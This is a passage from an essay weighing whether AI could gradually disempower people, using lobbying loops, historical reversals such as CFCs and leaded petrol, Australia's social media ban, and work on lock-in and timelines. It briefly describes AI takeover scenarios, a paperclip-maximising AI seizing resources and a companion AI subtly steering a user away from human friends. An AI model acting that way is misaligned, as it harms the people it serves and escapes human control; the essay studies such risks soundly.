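This suggests looking at how a change came about. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes permissible changes in preferences from manipulation, and points out that people also have preferences about how their preferences change. A man may be happy for a novel to change his view of marriage but not for an advertiser to do it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that people's wants often change because they have learned new facts. Such changes are fairly easy to accept, but it is harder to know what an AI system should do when someone's underlying values drift.

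A practical test is to tell people how they came to hold a value and see whether they keep it. Many speakers apparently dropped "delve" once they learned where it came from. Nadia might feel differently about human friends if she learned that her companion had subtly discouraged her from making them. Her feelings might not change if she learned that it had encouraged her to go out and she had preferred to stay in.

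Most upbringings would fail this test if it were applied strictly, since parents shape their children's values long before the children can argue with them. But a thousand families raise their children in many different ways, and the children later meet and can compare what they learned. If one company supplies the AI companions for all of these children, they may share a bias that none of them can see.

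The freedom to disagree matters for the same reason. Van de Poel describes how a custom can survive even when most people privately dislike it, because each thinks that the others approve. Surveys suggest that this happens with female genital cutting in several African countries, where the practice is more common than support for it. In Nadia's generation, many people might secretly want more human friends but never say so for fear of seeming needy, and open disagreement would reveal this. Whether people can object without being punished or ignored is a better guide than the number who do, because some views, such as support for slavery, are rare for good reason.

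Being able to go back is valuable too, because it limits the damage if people have judged a change wrongly and makes Elster's comparison possible. Nadia could give up her companion for a year and see which life she preferred afterwards. But reversibility does not separate good changes from bad ones. The abolition of slavery was a good change, and many countries have deliberately made it very hard to reverse.

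How a change came about is therefore the best guide to whether it is progress, while dissent and the ability to reverse the change protect people when they cannot tell. All three are easier to keep early on. If Nadia tried to live without her companion for a year while everyone else her age kept theirs, she would be looking for close friends among people who had never needed any. She would learn only what human friendship is like once most people have given it up. For a fair comparison, she would need to find a community where people still relied on each other.

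## Whether societies correct course in time

Nadia could do little on her own to bring back a way of life that everyone around her had given up, but a whole society can do more. People have used strikes, lawsuits, boycotts, laws and elections against earlier technologies. The fourth premise is that these may fail against slow change from AI.

### Why the usual restraints might fail together

When something goes wrong in one part of society, another part usually resists it. If a factory poisons a river, newspapers report it, voters complain and parliament passes a law. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this is a natural objection to their argument, since people could use politics and culture to defend their economic position if AI weakened it.

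They reply that the same channels carry harmful influence just as well. For decades, the tobacco industry used its profits to shape both government policy and public attitudes. AI companies could do the same, and most of the largest social media sites already belong to companies that have invested heavily in AI. But the tobacco example only partly supports this argument, because the industry delayed action for decades but eventually lost. In 1998 it agreed to pay American states more than $200 billion, and a much smaller share of Americans smoke now than in the 1960s.

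People who use one institution to protect themselves from another may also give the first more power over them. If a government regulates how AI affects culture, it gains power over what citizens read and watch while they are losing power over the government. If citizens instead take more direct control of the government, whoever can sway public opinion gains power over the law. Democracies already run these risks when they regulate broadcasters or hold referendums, and most have managed them.

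The most worrying part of the argument is that companies, ministries and individuals all face the same pressure at once to adopt AI, because it helps them. Suppose that the economy, the state and the culture each have a one in ten chance of failing to protect people. The chance that all three fail is one in a thousand if the failures are independent, but could be as high as one in ten if they share a single cause.

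### How profits could weaken the rules

Kulveit and colleagues describe a loop in which companies use their profits to influence politics and public opinion, then profit from the weaker rules that result.

A law requires a person to review every claim that an insurer refuses. Insurers have replaced most of their other staff with AI, which earns them an extra £100 million a year. They spend a tenth of this on lobbying, and on advertisements that describe human reviewers as slow and biased. Parliament then limits the requirement to claims above £5,000, which saves the insurers £120 million a year in reviewers' pay. They spend a tenth of that in the same way, parliament raises the limit to £50,000, and they save another £144 million. The reviewers who lose their jobs are the people best able to tell parliament about unfair refusals, so each change to the law leaves fewer informed people to object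 to the next one.

In this example, each £1 million of lobbying brings in £12 million, and a tenth of that goes back into lobbying. Each round is therefore 1.2 times as large as the one before, and the process stops only when the insurers run out of rules worth removing. If each £1 million brought in only £5 million, each round would be half as large as the one before. The gains would be £100 million, £50 million, £25 million and so on, and would never add up to more than £200 million. Such a loop therefore grows from round to round only if each £1 of gains leads to more than £1 of gains in the next round. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think that such loops exist, but do not estimate their strength.

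### The missing resistance

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks such scenarios wrongly leave out whatever would slow the loops down. They show a society sliding towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition", which is not how people have usually behaved.

The argument leaves out the fact that people respond to what they believe is happening, whether or not they are right. If enough customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, workers who blame AI for layoffs may organise against it even if the real cause was a bad business decision. This complicates the first premise, because people might react to a change before it has happened.

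Organised resistance is also missing. In 1811 and 1812, English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines that they blamed for low pay and lost work. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, the government sent thousands of soldiers, and a court in York hanged 17 men in January 1813. The textile machines stayed, but farm labourers who attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s had more success. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that threshing machines did not return on the same scale afterwards.

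Jedlička uses these revolts to argue that people are unlikely to accept disempowerment quietly. The revolts strongly support that claim, but they don't show that resistance works. Almost none of the rioters could vote, and the soldiers mostly obeyed orders. Jedlička points out that many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. But these professionals would probably also face organised opponents, since many people would by then earn their living from AI.

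Jedlička doubts that disempowerment would be the same everywhere, because countries also differ. The European Union has strong protections for workers, the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls how companies use AI, and the United States has relied mostly on voluntary measures. If one country kept its human claims handlers, others could see what they had lost and hire people from there to teach the work. Kulveit and colleagues worry that such a country would fall behind, so that the most powerful economies would be those whose people had the least power. Whether it fell behind would depend on how much it gave up by holding back. A country would lose little by keeping some claims handlers but might lose a great deal by keeping AI out of its army.

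### Upheaval before the technology arrives

Writers on AI use "technological singularity" for a hypothetical point at which AI advances so fast that it transforms society. Jedlička proposes the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society that people cause because they expect such a point to come. This could happen even if no AI that powerful existed. For example, a government that believed a rival was a year away from an all-powerful AI might seize its own country's AI companies, or voters who expected to lose their jobs might elect a party that promised to shut down data centres.

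The young mathematicians who have lost the motivation to do research show, on a small scale, how expectations can change behaviour early. On a larger scale, a prediction of disempowerment might provoke people to prevent it. But an upheaval could also make matters worse. Jedlička notes that a government that crushes a revolt may strengthen the existing order for decades. Revolutions are also very hard to predict, even for their participants, so nobody can count on one happening at the right time.

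### How far the two views can be reconciled

Kulveit and colleagues are less fatalistic than Jedlička suggests. They write that people can still intervene, and that a new stigma against an industry can slow a loop down by making it hard for companies to hire talented staff. They also discuss revolt, but expect that governments with advanced AI could predict unrest and stop it before it had any effect. Jedlička accepts that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted them. He also warns against survivorship bias, because societies have often escaped technological traps but that does not guarantee they will escape this one.

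The insurance example shows that they disagree about whether opposition can keep the multiplier below 1. If unions, journalists and campaigners block a quarter of what the insurers would gain in each round, the multiplier falls from 1.2 to 0.9 and the loop fades out, even though the insurers still make most of those gains. If AI makes campaigning less effective, so that only a tenth is blocked, the multiplier is 1.08 and the loop keeps growing.

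A scenario without any blocking will exaggerate the danger, as Jedlička argues, but AI could also reduce the blocking, as Kulveit and colleagues argue. Nobody has measured either effect, and their relative importance probably changes over time. People can resist most effectively while institutions still need them, but the harm may be hardest to see then. Fear of AI could help if it leads people to resist before the harm is easy to see, provided that they resist the right things.

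### Ozone, lead and cars

Societies have tried to abandon several established practices, with very different results. Four conditions seem to explain much of the difference: whether people could measure the harm, whether they had a substitute, whether only a few companies made the product, and whether the people harmed kept their political power.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, before anyone had shown that the ozone layer was thinning. In 1985 British scientists reported a huge seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol two years later, and by 2010 they had ended almost all production of CFCs. Scientists expect the ozone layer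 to recover by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica.

The phase-out of CFCs is the most successful reversal of its kind, and it met all four conditions. Instruments could measure ozone, a few chemical companies made most of the CFCs, and voters in rich countries feared skin cancer. The development of substitutes depended partly on politics. DuPont, the largest producer, dropped its research on them in the early 1980s, when new rules looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when they looked likely. Many of the substitutes are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to reduce those as well.

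Leaded petrol took much longer to phase out. Companies began selling it in the United States in 1923 because a lead additive made engines run more smoothly. Several workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning the following year. In 1925 Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that the harm would develop so gradually that almost everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government recognised it. He was right, and his argument was nearly the same as the one now made about AI. The last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, Algeria, stopped in 2021.

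Few companies made the lead additive for petrol, and engineers already knew in the 1920s that alcohol could do the same job. The missing condition was measurable harm. Doctors could recognise severe poisoning in a factory worker, but not the effect of small amounts of lead on millions of children, and for about forty years the industry paid for most of the research. Better measurements of lead in the environment and in children's bodies changed this in the 1960s and 1970s. Luck also helped, because American carmakers began fitting catalytic converters in the mid-1970s to reduce smog. Lead ruined the converters, so drivers of new cars had to buy unleaded petrol anyway.

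Lead is also an example of a company using its profits to weaken rules. In 2010 the chemicals company Innospec, by then the main remaining producer of the additive, admitted bribing officials abroad to protect its sales. The company delayed the end of leaded petrol in some countries but could not prevent it.

Cities that depend on cars have changed less. In the Netherlands, about 3,300 people died on the roads in 1971, including more than 400 children. Parents campaigned under the name *Stop de Kindermoord* ("Stop the Child Murder"), and after the oil crisis of 1973 Dutch cities built many more cycle paths. The Dutch now make more than a quarter of their trips by bicycle, though cars still account for most of the kilometres they travel. Giving up the car would be much harder in a spread-out American suburb, where the shops may be several miles away and there is no bus.

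The harm from cars is easy to measure, and the people harmed can vote. But most of them also drive, and reducing car use would affect millions of homes, offices and shops that only cars can reach, rather than a few producers who could be regulated. Even so, opinion can change quickly once people try an alternative. Before Stockholm began a trial charge for driving into the city in January 2006, most residents opposed it. Traffic across the charging boundary fell by about a fifth, and that September a narrow majority of the city's voters chose to keep the charge.

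### Australia's age limit for social media

The newest attempt concerns children's use of social media. Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required the main platforms to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from having accounts. The law does not punish children or parents. Platforms can be fined up to A$49.5 million, and in June 2026 the government announced plans to double the maximum, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026).

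The online safety regulator, eSafety, reported in *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* (2026) that platforms removed about 4.7 million accounts within weeks. That figure doesn't show how many children lost access, because one child can have several accounts or open a new one. eSafety's first evaluation, *Early days, early insights* (2026), compared a survey from just before the law took effect with another about three months after.

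| | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 10 to 15 with an account | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who say most of their age group use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Children who say those without it are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parents who feel pressure to allow what other parents allow | 22.6% | 17.3% |
| Parents unaware that their child had recently used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

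The share of children with a social media account fell by about a fifth. The share who used social media, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%, Xinhua reported. Other figures from the regulator show a larger fall in account ownership, from 49.7% to 31.3%, according to The Star's *Australia reports early success as under-16 social media accounts fall 37%* (2026).

Independent researchers found less change. Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act*, followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17. Three months after the law took effect, more than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms. Daily use had fallen slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds but not among 12- and 13-year-olds, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). A smaller study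 surveyed 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15 in July 2026. Of these, 57 had lost an account, but 105 had kept or created at least one, according to Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026). They spent about as much time on social media each day as a similar group had in 2024.

The platforms hardly enforced the law, so many children did not need to evade it. In the regulator's survey, half of those who still had an account said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Another 18% said it had guessed their age wrongly. This suggests that the companies are more responsible for the weak results than the children are, and governments can put pressure on companies. The communications minister, Anika Wells, said in December that tougher penalties had made platforms lock out more teenagers, according to Reuters' *Australia says strong-arming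 social media firms is starting to work* (2026). Wells has an interest in saying so, and later surveys will show whether it is true.

The changes in attitudes may matter more than the fall in accounts. A teenager who leaves social media loses touch with friends who stay, so leaving is easier if others leave too. The share of children who thought most of their age group used social media fell by 11 percentage points. If that share keeps falling, the coordination problem that keeps each child on the platforms will weaken. But more children may be hiding their use from their parents.

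Nobody yet knows how much good Australia's social media ban will do. *Debate*, a commentary in a scientific journal, describes the links between social media and poor mental health as weak and inconsistent, and says it is unclear which causes which. Bilston, Brown and colleagues surveyed 365 young Australians shortly before the ban took effect (*Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, 2026). Those who had ever used social media reported more anxiety, but whether they had used it explained only about 3% of the differences in anxiety across the whole group. Even that link might arise partly because anxious children turn to social media for comfort.

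Australia therefore acted without clear proof of harm, after a generation of children had grown up with social media. About two-thirds of Australian parents support the law. Other countries have not waited for the full results, and Britain will ban accounts for under-16s from May 2027, according to AP's *UK to ban social media for kids under the age of 16* (2026).

### Comparing the cases

| | Measurable harm | Substitute | Few producers | Harmed people keep political power | Result so far |
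|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Yes | Yes, after some research | Yes | Yes | Almost complete in about 35 years |
| Leaded petrol | Only after decades | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Complete for cars after 98 years |
| Car-dependent cities | Yes | In dense cities | No | Yes, but most also drive | Partial |
| Children's social media | Disputed | Partly | Yes | Yes, through parents | Small changes after a year |

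These conditions are a rough guide, because it is easy to find conditions that fit four cases after the fact. The abolition of slavery in the British Empire does not fit them well. Plantation owners were numerous and thought they had no good substitute, and enslaved people had no vote. Parliament still passed an abolition act in 1833, after decades of campaigning in Britain and a large revolt in Jamaica. It paid slave owners £20 million in compensation, about 40% of the government's yearly spending, and gave enslaved people nothing. People without political power can be freed from a harmful system, but they may wait a long time and others may set the terms.

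The cases also suggest that people can create these conditions. Researchers learned to measure low levels of lead, and the threat of rules led DuPont to look for substitutes. Someone who wants to keep AI correctable could therefore work to create whichever conditions are missing.

### Applying the conditions to AI

Some harms from AI are easy to measure, such as lost jobs. Others, such as citizens' loss of influence over policy, are harder to measure, as the harm from low levels of lead was in the 1920s. If the lead case is a guide, people will argue about these harms until someone finds a convincing way to measure them.

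Chemists improved the substitutes for CFCs over time, but the obvious substitute for AI is people, who become less able to replace it as their skills lapse. Competition between states also makes AI hard to give up, because countries may fear losing a war without it, which was not a concern with CFCs.

Few companies produce the most advanced AI, and governments could regulate them much as they regulated the makers of CFCs. But as Jedlička notes, some developers, including Meta and DeepSeek, have released models that anyone can download and run. Governments cannot easily recall those models. The habits and procedures that form around AI are also spread across millions of offices, schools and homes, so, like dependence on cars, they would probably be hard to reverse by regulating a few companies.

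The condition that matters most is that the people harmed have political power. For now, people in democracies who lose their jobs to AI do, because they can still vote, strike and protest. But advanced AI might make governments less dependent on their citizens, which CFCs, leaded petrol and Instagram never did. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even brutal governments of the past relied on people, and tended to collapse if they failed to meet people's basic needs. If AI removed that reliance, the earlier reversals would be a poor guide to what people could still correct.

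The fourth premise is therefore weak for some changes and strong for others. If AI tutors turned out to harm children, parents would probably get rid of them eventually, though it might take years, as it has with social media. Teachers and parents would still have votes, and the companies would have no army to stop them. It would be much harder to take back control from a government that had already automated its police, soldiers and tax base. Even in that case, the premise depends on AI becoming able to replace nearly everyone those institutions need, which it cannot yet do.

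### Resistance in 2026

Many people are already uneasy about AI. According to the Pew Research Center, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, most American adults said AI is developing too fast. These results suggest that society is not oblivious to AI's effects. But ChatGPT use has kept growing quickly, so unease does not stop people from using AI.

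Jedlička mentions that some opponents have held hunger strikes against the development of the most advanced AI or tried to sabotage models by feeding them bad training data. Neither tactic has slowed the industry much.

Strikes have achieved more. About 11,500 American film and television writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. Their new contract let writers use AI if the studio agreed, but barred studios from forcing them to use it or crediting it as a writer. In October 2024, dockworkers closed US East and Gulf Coast ports for three days over pay and automation, and later won a contract that restricted fully automated equipment. Both groups succeeded because their employers could not quickly replace them. Workers who want similar protection therefore have good reason to bargain for it before AI can do their jobs.

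Schools have also acted early. In September 2026 the two largest school districts in the United States restricted students' use of generative AI, as Education Week reported. New York City banned it in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. These districts acted less than four years after ChatGPT launched, whereas Australia passed its social media age limit about twenty years after Facebook launched. The districts' schools still have teachers who can teach without AI, so the bans cause relatively little disruption. The districts can do much less about what students use at home.

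These bans and strikes are evidence that people can push back before a change becomes hard to reverse. But they are mostly about things that people can easily see, such as a child using a chatbot for homework or a studio replacing a writer. Less visible uses of AI, such as a ministry summarising its letters, have led to hardly any strikes.

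## Whether these would be the largest and most lasting consequences

The fifth premise is that slow changes like these may together outweigh the accidents, crimes and layoffs that make the news. If they mattered less than AI's other effects, people would have good reason to worry about those effects first. Some writers make a stronger claim, which is much harder to show, that slow change ranks alongside a sudden takeover by AI.

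### Four measures of size

A change can be large because it affects many people, affects each of them deeply or lasts a long time. The choice of what to work on should also depend on how much people can alter the outcome by acting now. These considerations can conflict, as they do in these invented figures.

| | Wave of layoffs | Slow loss of influence |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | 10 million | 1 billion |
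| Loss to each, as a share of a good life | 20% | 1% |
| Years it lasts | 3 | 50 |
| Total loss, in years of good life | 6 million | 500 million |
| Share that action now could prevent | 50% | 0.1% |
| Years of good life saved | 3 million | 500,000 |

The slow change does about 80 times as much harm in total as the layoffs, although each person barely feels it. Someone who could work on only one of them should still choose the layoffs, because the same effort there prevents six times as much harm.

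The comparison also depends on how likely each outcome is. If the layoffs were certain and the slow change had a 1% chance, the expected loss would be 6 million years from the layoffs and 5 million from the slow change.

The loss to each person is even harder to estimate. Nadia would probably say that her generation's way of life makes people better off, in which case the 500 million years would be a gain. Multiplying the 1% by a billion people gives a very large total, but it doesn't settle the dispute over the 1%.

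### Two routes to catastrophe

Most writing on AI catastrophe is about a decisive event. In the best-known example, a factory owner tells a superintelligent AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it seizes the world's resources to do so, destroying humanity in the process. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a second, "accumulative" route, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

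In the decisive route, a single AI system does the damage. It can reach almost every part of society, and each resource it gains makes it harder to stop. In the accumulative route, many ordinary AI systems each harm some part of society, such as banking or the news. Trouble in one part worsens trouble in the others, and society becomes less able to absorb each new shock.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made it hard for people to agree on facts. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and the United States and China lead rival economic blocs. Society still functions until an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and few trust what they hear. Governments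 are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

This kind of weakening is easy to miss because nothing fails at first. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh compares it to the build-up to a financial crisis. Suppose one of ten banks suddenly has to pay out £15 million. If each bank holds £10 million in cash, it can borrow the other £5 million. If each holds only £2 million, it can still borrow the remaining £13 million from the other nine. If each holds £1 million, all ten together do not have enough, and the bank fails. Someone who counted only bank failures would think the banks were as safe with £2 million as with £10 million. Vredenburgh doubts that accidents will prompt people to correct every risk of this kind, because a weakening system can absorb accidents until it is close to collapse.

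The 2040 scenario only partly supports the fifth premise. It shows how a catastrophe might happen, but not how likely one is. It also ends in a crash that everyone would notice, and the attack that triggers it is misuse. Many slow changes, such as the disappearance of human claims handlers, might never lead to a crash.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a crisis in one region can quickly reach all the others, as COVID-19 did. This is a good reason to think that a collapse could be global, but it gives little reason to expect a permanent one. Most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years.

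Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh replies that the world is that complex, and that people can at least use a realistic model to decide what to monitor. This is a fair defence of the model's usefulness, but researchers have yet to test the model with simulations or historical data.

### Slow change, takeover and misuse

| | Slow social change | Sudden takeover | Misuse |
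|---|---|---|---|
| People affected | Possibly everyone, but unevenly | Everyone | From one victim to billions |
| Depth | Disputed; from a smaller say in government to lost livelihoods | Loss of all control, and perhaps death | From a stolen password to death |
| Duration | Long, if people cannot regain their influence | Probably permanent | Usually limited, unless it kills nearly everyone or entrenches a ruler |
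| What action now can change | Uncertain | Disputed, but few companies could build such an AI | Often a lot, through familiar security measures |

A takeover is at least as bad as slow change in the first three rows, so slow change could matter more only if it were much more likely or much easier to alter. Slow change has larger and more lasting consequences than most misuse. Most crimes that people commit with AI will hurt some victims badly but leave everyone else's lives mostly unchanged, while a change in how governments treat their citizens could affect whole populations for generations. The worst kinds of misuse, such as releasing an engineered virus, could still be worse than almost any slow change.

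The dangers of slow change and sudden disaster also overlap. A government that has handed its army to AI systems has fewer people who could resist a takeover, and a ministry whose staff no longer understand its systems is easier to attack. Part of the case for worrying about slow change is that it makes sudden disasters more likely, so anyone adding up the dangers should take care not to count that harm twice.

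### When disempowerment is permanent

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment. Humanity must lose meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term direction and every realistic means of regaining it. Both conditions could be met while people remain alive and prosperous. Depending on AI or handing over decisions for a while is not enough to meet them.

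Suppose an AI system writes all of a ministry's policies. Citizens have lost influence, but they can recover it if parliament can still replace the system with human staff. They may be unable to recover it if nobody understands the system well enough to replace it and the government would ignore a vote to try.

The second condition is much harder to meet than the hardening in premise 2. Governments got rid of leaded petrol even though it had lasted 98 years and had a powerful industry behind it. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that permanence needs its own evidence, beyond evidence that a harm is severe or long-lasting. So far, the evidence on AI is about small shifts in work, skill and habits, nearly all of which people could still reverse.

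Sienicki and Sienicki also show how an estimate of AI risk can leave out gradual disempowerment by mistake. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI causes a worldwide catastrophe, and a 20% chance that such a catastrophe would lead to extinction, permanent collapse or permanent disempowerment. The risk from catastrophes is then 2%. If there is also a 2% chance that people gradually lose their influence for good in the other 90% of futures, that adds 1.8%, so anyone who considered only catastrophes would miss nearly half of the total risk. These percentages are invented, and Sienicki and Sienicki offer no estimates of their own.

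The definition of disempowerment leaves open how influence must be shared among humans. If a few thousand owners of AI companies controlled the world's future, some humans would still have influence, so by one reading humanity would not be disempowered, even though the other eight billion people would have little or no say.

### Why AI might stop institutions from decaying

Power arrangements have rarely lasted very long. In Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel suggests states have a kind of half-life. Ancient Egypt was a great power for thousands of years, but its culture has little influence today. If a typical state had a half-life of 200 years, it would have about a 3% chance of lasting 1,000 years and a 0.1% chance of lasting 2,000.

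This decay happens because rulers die and their successors want different things, foreign powers invade or interfere, and new technologies and social changes upset the old order. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AI could overcome all of these. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person.

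Suppose a government with no serious rivals wants to preserve its constitution forever. It trains an AI system to understand and enforce the constitution, then puts that system in charge of the police and the army. It stores copies in many places so that no fire or earthquake can destroy them all. When a new question comes up, officials can ask a fresh copy of the original system what the constitution requires, whereas no government has been able to consult its founders after their deaths.

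Computers can also preserve information almost perfectly. Suppose each copy of a document has a one in a thousand chance every year of getting a particular letter wrong. If a computer compares three copies each year and keeps the majority version, an error survives only if at least two copies get the letter wrong in the same year. The chance of that is about three in a million. With five copies, at least three must get it wrong, and the chance falls to about one in 100 million.

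The same method could help if AI systems' values changed as they learned. Many copies could vote on each decision so that random changes cancelled out, but this would not help if all the copies changed in the same direction. To prevent that, a very cautious government might stop its AI systems from considering any argument that could change their values, or even halt progress in philosophy.

Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could last for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up. They claim only that this would be possible. They add that AI systems could end up in charge instead if people fail to work out how to give them exactly the values their makers intend, which nobody yet knows how to do.

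The philosopher William MacAskill thinks something of this kind is fairly likely. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes other ways today's values could outlast the people who hold them. A dictator could live indefinitely, or fill the government with AI copies of himself. Rulers could also design future citizens, most of whom would probably be AI systems, to approve of the regime, which would make it unnecessary to spy on them. Some people might alter their own minds so that they could never doubt their religion or party.

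MacAskill estimates that about a third of the uncertainty about how good the long-term future will be (measured as expected variance) will be resolved this century, mostly by events other than human extinction or a takeover by AI. If this is right, people who worry only about those two dangers are overlooking a lot. But the estimate is one person's judgement, and it gives little support to the idea that slow change in particular matters. MacAskill is thinking mainly of explosive technological growth, in which the relevant decisions could all come within years or decades.

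### Objections to very long lock-in

Even sympathetic writers have doubts. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this may be the most important century in history, partly because AI could make societies extremely stable, but he concedes in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in* that this part of the case is "pretty hand-wavy". The economist Robin Hanson agrees with most of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, but objects in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that it confuses two ways in which values might stop changing. One power might take over and forbid change, or competition might gradually favour whichever values spread best. A constitution might prevent a takeover but would do little to stop competition.

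A more basic objection is that, apart from the major religions, history offers few examples of lock-in lasting even hundreds of years. MacAskill replies that past change does not guarantee future change, and compares society to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always comes to rest. Friction slows the wheel, but it is less clear what would slow social change. MacAskill suggests that people might eventually discover nearly every useful technology, after which no new invention could upset the existing order. We are very far from knowing that this will happen.

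This kind of lock-in also differs from gradual disempowerment. A government that preserves its constitution for ever must know what it wants and have the power to enforce it. In the account by Kulveit and colleagues, nobody needs to be in charge, so laws, fashions and dominant companies might keep changing. People's lack of influence could still last through these changes for a very long time without anyone trying to preserve it, as long as no institution came to need them again. Farming has similarly outlasted every ancient state that depended on it.

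### The Englishman of 1780

A change can be very important even if it is almost impossible to steer. Leverage is the ability of people acting now to change a long-run outcome in a direction they can foresee. In the 2018 talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel imagines an Englishman in 1780 who knows that industry will transform the world and wants this to go well for people living now, but it is hard to think of anything useful he could have done.

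In 2020, Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues that someone living at the start of the Industrial Revolution might have tried to influence which countries industrialised first, or helped inventions spread faster. But Britain's dominance faded within about 200 years, and existing institutions may have left individuals little room to change the outcome. Someone living at the start of farming would have had even less chance of influencing its long-run effects, since the changes were probably too slow for anyone to notice.

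This objection is particularly strong against slow change. An insurance manager who keeps hiring trainees protects one office's skills for a while but has almost no effect on what millions of other managers do.

One member of Garfinkel's audience replied that AI differs from the steam engine because it solves problems itself. Garfinkel agreed that people might hand over more and more responsibility to machines until they could no longer take it back. But if the handover took a thousand years, he was not optimistic that people today could do much to shape it. On this view, a very slow loss of control would be one of the least useful dangers to work on now, however serious it was.

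Readers of the talk added two other replies. The first was that an AI accident might kill everyone and safety research could help prevent it, whereas early industry posed no comparable risk. This is a good reason to work on sudden disasters, but it doesn't bear on slow change. The second was that inventors had little choice about the shape of the wheel, because a triangular one would not have worked, whereas engineers can build powerful AI in many different ways. Switching between designs later may be expensive, so early choices could last. For example, companies could design AI tutors to do children's homework or to make children work harder, and schools might stay with whichever design they adopted first.

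The 1780s also offer more encouraging examples. In 1787, delegates in Philadelphia wrote the US constitution, and Garfinkel thinks they would be pleased that the separation of powers has survived, even if much else horrified them. That same year, a small group in London founded a committee to abolish the slave trade, and Parliament banned it in 1807. Both groups concentrated on particular rules that one institution could adopt and later generations would find hard to overturn, rather than trying to steer the whole economy. With AI, a law about who may command automated soldiers might have a similarly lasting influence.

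Acting early can also leave a useful but imperfect legacy. Lempel gives the example of a 1970s meeting where scientists discussed the ethics of genetic engineering, well before the technology had large effects. Some of the norms they agreed on have lasted, but others are out of date and do not cover some experiments that many people now consider dangerous.

Garfinkel's test is also very demanding, because passing it means improving the world two centuries later. Reformers in industrial Britain helped people a lot over the following fifty years by limiting working hours and building sewers. Helping the next two generations takes much less foresight than influencing the year 2250. In 2018, Garfinkel still recommended working on AI safety and governance, partly because probably fewer than a hundred people in the world were working on their very long-term effects.

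### Will AI leave time for slow change?

Some people expect AI to surpass human experts at nearly everything within a few years. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which this happens by the end of 2027. Others expect society to change much more slowly, however good AI becomes.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known version of the slower view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They separate the invention of AI methods, the development of products and the adoption of those products, and argue that each has its own speed limit. In an earlier study of about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, such as who will commit a crime or mistreat a child, they found that most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. They expect AI's largest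 effects to take decades. They also expect people and organisations to stay in control, with more and more jobs consisting of supervising AI.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. The evidence so far is mixed. People took up ChatGPT extremely quickly, but most firms that use AI still use it lightly. AI's surprisingly fast recent progress is evidence against the view that its abilities would improve slowly, but much weaker evidence against the claim that organisations change slowly.

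If the fast view is right, the most important events will probably be sudden, and slow change will matter less by comparison. Skills will also have less time to lapse. A claims handler who was 30 when the insurance office stopped hiring trainees in 2026 will be only 34 in 2030, and could still teach others. By 2060 the same handler will be 64 and close to retirement.

Rapid AI progress would not remove the risk of recognising social change too late. If AI could do nearly every job by 2030, governments and employers could stop needing most people within a decade or two. Australia took about twenty years after Facebook's launch to pass an age limit for social media, so a change that takes ten years could be over before governments respond. Such a change would be slow only in the sense that no single event marked it, and people would recognise it late because it happened too quickly for them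 to understand.

Fast progress also brings important decisions closer. In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (Forethought, January 2026), MacAskill and Mia Taylor argue that this doesn't obviously give people more leverage today, partly because they would have less time to find out which measures work.

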